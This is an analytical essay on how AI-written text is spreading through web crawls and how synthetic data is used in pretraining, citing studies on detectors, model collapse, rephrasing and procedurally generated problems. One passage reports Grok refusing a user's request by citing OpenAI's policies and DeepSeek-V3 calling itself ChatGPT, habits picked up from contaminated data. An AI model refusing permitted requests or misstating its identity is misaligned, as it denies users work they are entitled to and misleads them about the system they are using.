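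Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the snapshots of 2025 and 2026. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on deliberately contaminated data and found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, but its experiments were very small. The pretraining losses of leading models also fell sharply in 2026, although their developers may have filtered out much of the AI text first.

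Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula for long-run error gives some idea of how much the share matters. If a share s of each new crawl is unchecked model output, the error is about 1/(1 − s²) times that of the first model:

| AI share of each new crawl | Long-run error compared with the first model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 times |
| 35% | 1.14 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |

The predicted harm depends heavily on how common AI text is expected to become. In this model, the web would have been a poor source of training data at 90% AI text, but at today's 10% the effect would be hard to measure. Dolezal and colleagues argue that their figure of 35% makes model collapse an empirical concern rather than a theoretical risk, but that figure is the share among new pages. Developers can lower the share further by adding new crawls to the old ones instead of replacing them. Across all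 of Bestvater and colleagues' samples since January 2021, the detector flagged only about 4% of .com pages.

### Filtering out AI text

Some developers have acted on this risk. The *DeepSeek-V4* report describes filters that remove "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. It does not disclose how the filters work or how much they removed. The filters seem to be aimed more at mass-produced content than at AI-written text in general. Websites with thousands of near-identical pages existed long before ChatGPT, and developers can often recognise them by their shared template without an AI detector.

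A good detector could do more. If 100 of 1,000 pages are AI text, a detector that misses 2% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would remove 98 AI pages and 9 human pages, cutting the AI share from 10% to about 0.2%. With a 20% miss rate, the share would still fall to about 2%. Losing 1% of the human text matters little unless the losses fall mainly on one group of writers or one kind of text.

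Compute isn't much of an obstacle either. Open Pangram has about 3 billion parameters, so it needs about 6 billion operations per token. Running it over 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 0.01% of the estimated 5 × 10^26 for frontier pretraining.

It is harder to find a detector that works on everything a crawl contains. Dolezal and colleagues compared four detectors. Pangram's commercial detector made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, in five languages, although the length test used only 20 AI texts and 20 human ones for each range of lengths. Pangram gave the researchers free use of its software after they had chosen it. The detection rate of Binoculars, a well-known free detector, fell by 11 percentage points when AI text was inside a web page's code, and it had more trouble with Claude's writing than with GPT-4o's. Another detector, DivEye, could not separate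 human from AI text in most languages other than English. Even Pangram failed to detect text from two OpenAI models that predate chatbots.

A developer may not need to judge single pages at all. SynthSentry, the method that Myakala and colleagues propose, judges whole batches of documents in three steps:

1. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is. AI text tends to score low on variety and disagreement.
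2. It compares these measurements with those of a reference sample written before AI text was common, and combines the differences into one distance.
3. It discards the batches furthest from the reference until the remaining corpus looks normal.

In small tests, the distance correctly ranked corpora by how contaminated they were, and it did almost as well when the AI text came from a family of models that the researchers had held out. But legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive and can look artificial. A simple cutoff produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and fixing this required more careful calibration. The researchers also found it risky to discard more text than was contaminated, which a developer could easily do without knowing the true amount.

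Ordinary quality filters cannot replace detection of machine-generated text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps a crawler in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Common Crawl captured 36 pages of one such maze in two of its 2025 crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of the 36. It contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page among 443 million does no harm, but fluent text with false claims would be much harder for such filters to catch than this gibberish. A filter that selects for clear, polished prose might even rate it highly.

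The 2022 dilemma therefore has only a partial answer. Detectors can now recognise most unedited text from current models, so developers can manage the contamination that is both bad and recognisable. Some of the text they would remove this way is useful, as the experiments with rephrased web pages showed. Nobody has measured the text that is poor but passes for human.

### Harms other than collapse

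Contamination can change a model without making it worse at predicting text. In December 2023 Grok, xAI's chatbot, refused a user's request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said the company had accidentally picked up some of the ChatGPT output that filled the web. A year later DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, though outsiders couldn't tell whether this came from web pages or from deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers. Developers can easily correct a model that misstates its name in post-training, but they have more trouble noticing subtler habits it picked up from another model, such as what it refuses or which opinions it treats as neutral.

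Concerns about AI text also extend to style and variety. Dolezal and colleagues asked 853 American adults about six beliefs about AI text, and most agreed with each. For each belief, the researchers then checked whether a corresponding measurement rose or fell with the share of AI text across their monthly samples.

| Belief about the web as AI text spreads | What the researchers measured | Correlation with AI share | Supported? |
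|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | Yes |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | Yes |
| False statements become more common | Share of factual claims that human checkers refuted | −0.19 | No |
| Pages link less to other sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Texts become longer and emptier | How much a text can be compressed | −0.02 | No |
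| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | No |

A direct comparison of AI and human pages also backs the two supported beliefs. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. The comparison matters because a correlation between monthly averages is weak evidence by itself. The AI share rose throughout the period, so it would correlate with anything else that was rising.

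The four negative results offer limited reassurance. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The measure of style was also crude, because two writers with very different voices use many of the same three-character sequences. The study neither confirms nor refutes the belief, held by 83% of those surveyed, that individual styles were disappearing.

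For developers, the main risk in these findings is that new crawls add less variety than their size suggests. A model trained on them may pick up a narrower range of ideas and a more positive tone, and its output then goes back onto the web. These changes would barely show up in average benchmark scores.

AI text may also displace human writing, which would lower the supply forecasts. If the web grows by 10% a year and 35% of the new text comes from AI, the human part grows by only 6.5%. By 2028 the stock of human text would be about 12% smaller than Epoch AI projected. Demand was growing so fast in that forecast that the stock would run out less than two months earlier.

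### Prevalence and consequence

The prediction that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2025 was wrong for text by all of these counts, and so was the version for 2026. The highest credible figure is about half, and it applies only to new articles. These studies can't test Schick's remarks about audiovisual content, because none of them measured video or sound, and a deadline of 2030 has not passed. The version that counts content made "at least in part" by AI is nearly impossible to test, because no detector can tell whether a writer asked a chatbot for an outline.

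The prediction was still right that AI text would increase, and few people in 2020 would have expected AI to help write a third of new web pages within five years. Someone who predicted only a large and rapid rise, without giving a number, would deserve credit.

The strongest version of the forecast about harm to training assumed a web made up almost entirely of AI text. That hasn't happened, so this version can't be tested. The weaker version, that growing contamination would make each new crawl worse for training, failed in the FineWeb experiment, the one large public comparison, which ended in early 2024. The share of AI text on .com pages has more than doubled since then, so repeating the experiment on the 2026 crawls would be a much better test.

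## Forecasts of how far synthetic data could replace human text

Developers who deliberately generate synthetic text for training can choose its source material, style and amount. Some forecasters doubted that a model could learn much from another model's writing, while others expected synthetic data to make up most AI training data within a few years.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this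 text.

At first the imitation seemed to work. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, showed the reverse:

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
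| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style from the broad mix, and raters without expert knowledge mistook that style for substance. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training also gave a list 13% of the time, and the model trained to imitate ChatGPT did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time.

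Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a weaker model could match ChatGPT on all tasks only with a far larger and more varied dataset, closer in size to a pretraining corpus. They thought it unclear whether anyone could collect one, or whether it would be worth the effort. They advised developers of open models to build better base models instead.

The 2023 study's conclusion still looks right for small sets of general chat, but later results don't support the broader claim in its title. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. The Qwen model already knew a good deal of mathematics, so it mainly had to learn from the examples how to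 use that knowledge. The 2023 study had already found that imitation works for a narrow task, and had recommended it to developers with a strong base model.

### Altman and Epoch AI in 2024

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised a more general doubt at a United Nations conference in Geneva in May 2024. He said OpenAI had generated plenty of synthetic data for experiments. But he thought it would be very strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in, because that seemed inefficient. (A quadrillion tokens is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock of human text.) He cared more about the quality of data than about its source.

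A week later, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had only been shown to help reliably in "relatively narrow domains like math and coding". They still expected developers to overcome the shortage, because spending, which then went mostly to chips, would shift towards data if data became the bottleneck.

### Gartner's 60%

The most quoted optimistic forecast, from the research and consulting firm Gartner, was that 60% of the data used to develop AI and analytics projects would be synthetic by 2024. The wording dates to at least July 2021, when the Gartner analyst Andrew White used it as the title of a blog post. An article published by INFORMS (2022), a society for operations research and analytics, repeated it in March 2022. In April, Tech Brew (2022) gave the figure as 60% of "all AI training data", leaving out analytics projects. In August 2023, Gartner (2023) itself wrote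 of "60% of data for AI", up from 1% in 2021. Gartner's *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022) also predicted that synthetic data would "completely overshadow" real data in AI models by 2030.

The forecast was not about text for language models. Tech Brew gave purchase records, computer-generated faces and driving simulations as examples of synthetic data, and Gartner wrote about banks and cashierless shops. Gartner's analyst also counted anonymised records as a form of data synthesis.

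Gartner's forecast is best rated "untestable", because nobody counts the data in all the world's AI projects and Gartner didn't specify in its statements whether the 60% refers to projects, records or bytes. If the forecast had been about pretraining text, it would have been wrong, because the large published models of 2024 used less than 60% synthetic text, most of them far less.

### The phi models

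Researchers at Microsoft made the best case for synthetic text. In June 2023 they published *Textbooks Are All You Need*, which introduced phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. It solved about half the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and outperformed many much larger models. Despite the title, about 6 billion of its 7 billion distinct training tokens were filtered code from the web. GPT-3.5 wrote the rest as textbooks and exercises.

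Its successor, phi-1.5, came closer to the title's claim. About 80% of the tokens it processed in training were new synthetic text, and it matched models five times its size on tests of everyday reasoning. The team correctly predicted that making synthetic datasets would soon become an important technical skill and a central research topic.

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Rephrasing the Web* that Microsoft had kept most of the process behind its phi models private. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the models gained from better-written training text or from topics that happened to suit the tests.

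In December 2024, Microsoft published the full training data mixture for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, which made the debate easier to settle. Synthetic text made up 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens the model processed, and rewritten web pages another 15%. The remaining 45% was code, filtered web pages, and books and other acquired material.

### Tokens generated and tokens used

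The share of synthetic text in a training run can mean two things, and phi-4 shows how far apart they can be. Microsoft's report lists about 290 billion distinct synthetic tokens and about the same amount of rewritten web text. The model read the synthetic text almost 14 times:

40% × 10 trillion ÷ 290 billion ≈ 13.8 passes

Microsoft's phi-4 processed 5.5 trillion tokens of model-written text, but Microsoft had generated only about 0.6 trillion for the final mixture and repeated them. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, which they fitted to ordinary text, the last pass would have been worth a little over 40% as much as fresh text. Microsoft still found that extra passes over the synthetic data helped more than adding new web pages.

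Other developers generate more synthetic data than they use. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on NVIDIA's smallest model of that generation, describes a set of science questions that the team generated from 9 million documents. The team trained on the questions from only 4.5 million of those documents.

| Model | Tokens processed in pretraining | Synthetic text in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 15.6 trillion | None from other models |
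| phi-4 (December 2024) | About 10 trillion | 5.5 trillion processed, about 0.6 trillion distinct |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 15.5 trillion | Rephrased text, amount not published |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | 25 trillion | 2.1 trillion newly rephrased, plus older rephrased text and synthetic code |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion generated for a 20-trillion-token pool |

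Even Meta relied on synthetic data later in training. It generated more than 2.7 million coding examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1.

NVIDIA produced its 2.1 trillion synthetic tokens by applying five rewriting instructions to fairly good pages in 110 Common Crawl snapshots. It had previously rewritten only the best pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* also gives a total of 2.5 trillion new web tokens, but not all of these are synthetic, because the total includes ordinary pages from three recent snapshots.

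The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes a 17-trillion-token training run for Trinity Large. The synthetic share of those tokens depends on how Arcee sampled its data pool. If it sampled evenly, about 6.8 trillion tokens, or 40%, were synthetic. The share would be closer to half if it used all the synthetic text once.

A few small models have been trained only on synthetic text, including two that the French company Pleias trained and released in November 2025, the larger with 321 million parameters. Their synthetic text still started from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Among larger models, NVIDIA's 2026 releases also used synthetic text, while the synthetic share of DeepSeek's training data is unknown.

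### How rephrasing works

Much of the synthetic text in these models is rephrased web text. Maini and colleagues called their version of the method WRAP, and it works like this:

1. The developer cuts web pages into passages. Maini and colleagues kept them to 300 tokens, because their model often lost information from longer ones.
2. A model rewrites each passage in a chosen style.
3. The developer may compare the rewrite with the original and discard it if the meaning has changed. Moonshot did this for Kimi K2.
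4. The developer mixes the rewrites with the original pages, half and half in WRAP, so that the new model also learns to cope with typos and slang.

Suppose a developer has a travel blog post that reads "lake orla is FREEZING lol, 9 degrees in august!! its all glacier water, click for hotels". A Wikipedia-style rewrite might be "Lake Orla receives its water from a glacier and is only 9°C in August." A second rewrite might be a question about why the lake is so cold in summer, with the answer that a glacier feeds it. All three texts contain the same two facts, the lake's temperature and the source of its water.

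The extra texts are useful partly because they contain less clutter per token, and partly because questions and answers are closer to what people want from a chatbot. Varied wording also helps a model retrieve what it has read. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed this in 2023 with invented biographies. A model that had seen one fixed biography per person could recite it, but could answer only about 10% of questions about people who were not in its practice questions. With several differently worded and ordered biographies of each person, it answered more than 90%.

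Moonshot found a smaller effect on real text. It trained models on Wikipedia-type material and tested them on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Models scored 23.8% after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. In the full training run, Moonshot rephrased each collection at most twice.

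Rephrased text mostly repeats the facts in the original, but the rewriting model can add some from its own knowledge. In the WRAP experiments, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 34.1% to 44.0% with rephrased text alone. Maini and colleagues suspect that their rewriting model had corrected some false beliefs. A model can also introduce errors, such as placing Lake Orla in the wrong country.

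### Controlled comparisons

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Training on 85 billion tokens of web text plus rephrased versions of that text gave an average score of 49.4% on eight general tests. Training on the web text alone gave 47.4%, and doubling the amount of web text did not raise the score (47.3%). They estimate that rephrasing made training about three times as fast. Two simpler ways to vary the text, swapping in synonyms and deleting random words, worked much worse.

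Rewriting took about 25,000 GPU-hours, at least twice as much as training one of these small models. This compute matters less to a developer who trains a large model, or several models, on the same rewrites.

The most thorough public comparison is *BeyondWeb* (2025) by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and prepared the data for Trinity Large. In one set of experiments, DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 14 tests. In the table, "web text" means the same 10 billion tokens of good-quality pages unless marked otherwise.

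| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion distinct web tokens | 46.2% |
| Web text and model-written continuations | 46.2% |
| Web text and summaries | 46.7% |
| Web text and textbook-style data | 47.1% |
| Web text and rephrased lower-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Web text and rephrasings of the same pages | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full recipe | 50.4% |

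*BeyondWeb* reports that rephrasing the same pages gave a better model than collecting twice as many, and presents this as a way past the data wall. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the rewriting model had learned from trillions of tokens and some of that knowledge may have ended up in the rewrites. The researchers raise this problem for the continuations, but it also applies to the rephrasings.

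The researchers also tried to isolate the reasons for the gain. Training on summaries, which pack more information into each token, added only 1.2 points over training on the original text twice. In a separate test, raising the share of conversational web text from under 4% to 50% added 0.9 points. Both gains were much smaller than the full recipe's.

At a larger scale, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens scored 63.7% with the full recipe and 56.6% with lightly filtered web text. With the full recipe, the model matched the web-only score after 23 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speedup. Part of that speedup came from DatologyAI's careful selection of starting pages. Compared with NVIDIA's synthetic data, which also started from good pages, the speedup was 2.7-fold.

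### Problems written by a program

A program can also produce training data without any source text. To make a word problem, it picks random quantities, writes the question from a set of rules and calculates the answer. It can produce an almost endless supply of problems this way, and doesn't need a stronger model to write the solutions.

In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) built 50 such generators for subjects including logic, planning and code. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on web text and instructions, then repeated the run with 20% of the tokens replaced by generated problems. The table shows their results alongside those of three rival collections.

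| Source of the generated problems | DROP (reading and arithmetic) | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | MMLU, non-technical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

The large gain on DROP is encouraging, but two of the four collections lowered that score slightly and three lowered the score on puzzles. The researchers had also designed their own collection for this kind of training, while two of the competing collections were made mainly for reinforcement learning.

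A program's answers aren't always right, either. Sileo and colleagues found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. One scorer gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank.

The gains can be much larger when the training tasks closely resemble the test. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on recorded attempts at tasks that an AI agent solves by typing commands into a computer. They adapted some of these tasks from existing problems and generated others. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 27.4%, and it outscored a Qwen coding model 15 times its size.

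### Where synthetic data fell short

Nearly all of this work still depends on human writing. Rephrasing requires existing pages, and NVIDIA generated its science questions from passages in real documents. Sileo and colleagues' generators need no source text, but the researchers used them to train models that had already learned language from human text. Maini and colleagues also found that models trained only on rewrites were much worse at predicting many kinds of real text, partly because the rewrites were too tidy.

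Whether a stronger teacher model was needed depended on the task. In DatologyAI's tests, a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters was almost as useful as one with 8 billion, and the weakest of four model families produced the best data. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on data that included web pages rephrased by a Qwen model of about the same size, and Nemotron then beat the Qwen model's base version on most benchmarks. Some methods use much larger models. *RePro* (2025) describes ProX, in which a 70-billion-parameter model marks up sample pages with edits and a tiny model learns to apply such edits to the rest. NVIDIA used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1 to generate difficult new questions and worked solutions.

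A student model can outperform the teacher model whose output it was trained on, at least on some tasks. Microsoft's phi-4, whose main teacher was GPT-4o, scored 80.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while GPT-4o scored 74.6%. Gudibande and colleagues had expected the original model's performance to be a rough ceiling for its imitators. That may hold for plain copying, but Microsoft also filtered and revised the generated text, and human text made up much of the training data.

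Factual knowledge is the clearest weakness of synthetic data. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter test model with no original web pages, and it scored about 12 points higher than an earlier phi model on the HumanEval coding test but about 15 points lower on trivia questions. Replacing half of the synthetic text with rewritten web pages cut the trivia gap to about 8 points. The finished phi-4 scored 3% on SimpleQA, against GPT-4o's 39%, though phi-4 is probably a much smaller model and Microsoft had trained it to decline questions when unsure.

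The effect of limited variety in synthetic text shows up mostly in long training runs. When DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, the advantage from a single style, such as questions and answers, levelled off or shrank, while a more varied mixture kept its advantage. Maini and colleagues had found little benefit from combining two styles, but their test used only 150 billion tokens, which may have been too few for the difference to show.

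These limits show that each doubter was partly right. The 2023 imitation study was right that copying style doesn't supply missing knowledge. It was too cautious about scale, since developers now generate trillions of tokens, mostly by rewriting human text rather than collecting a chatbot's answers. Epoch AI's judgement was reasonable for June 2024, when the WRAP results were new and covered only small models. The biggest gains are still in mathematics, coding and other work that a program can check, but rephrasing has since brought smaller gains on general tests too, which supports Epoch AI's optimism about new methods.

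Altman's remark also holds up if taken literally, because no published model has trained on close to a quadrillion synthetic tokens. It would be wrong as a general claim that synthetic data is inefficient. The phi team's own ablation undermined the optimists' idea that textbooks are all a model needs.

### The closed models

The companies with the strongest models have said little about their use of synthetic data. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 and Grok among the models whose developers reported large-scale use of rephrasing or clear gains from it, but gives no amounts. In June 2025 Elon Musk said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and removing errors, and then retrain on the result. Outsiders can't tell how much of this xAI did, or who decided what counted as an error.

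OpenAI used its own earlier models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra. A company at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from, so it presumably relies on rewriting text, filtering out bad output, and spending more computation on each answer than its finished model will. How much of this text goes into pretraining, and how much only into later stages, is unknown.

If a closed model's training set has grown mainly through synthetic rewrites of existing text, its developer may be using no more human text than Meta did in 2024. If the growth came from newly collected human text, the stock of human text is shrinking relative to demand, much as Epoch AI expected. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how many distinct human and synthetic tokens the training set contains, and how many times the developer trained on each.
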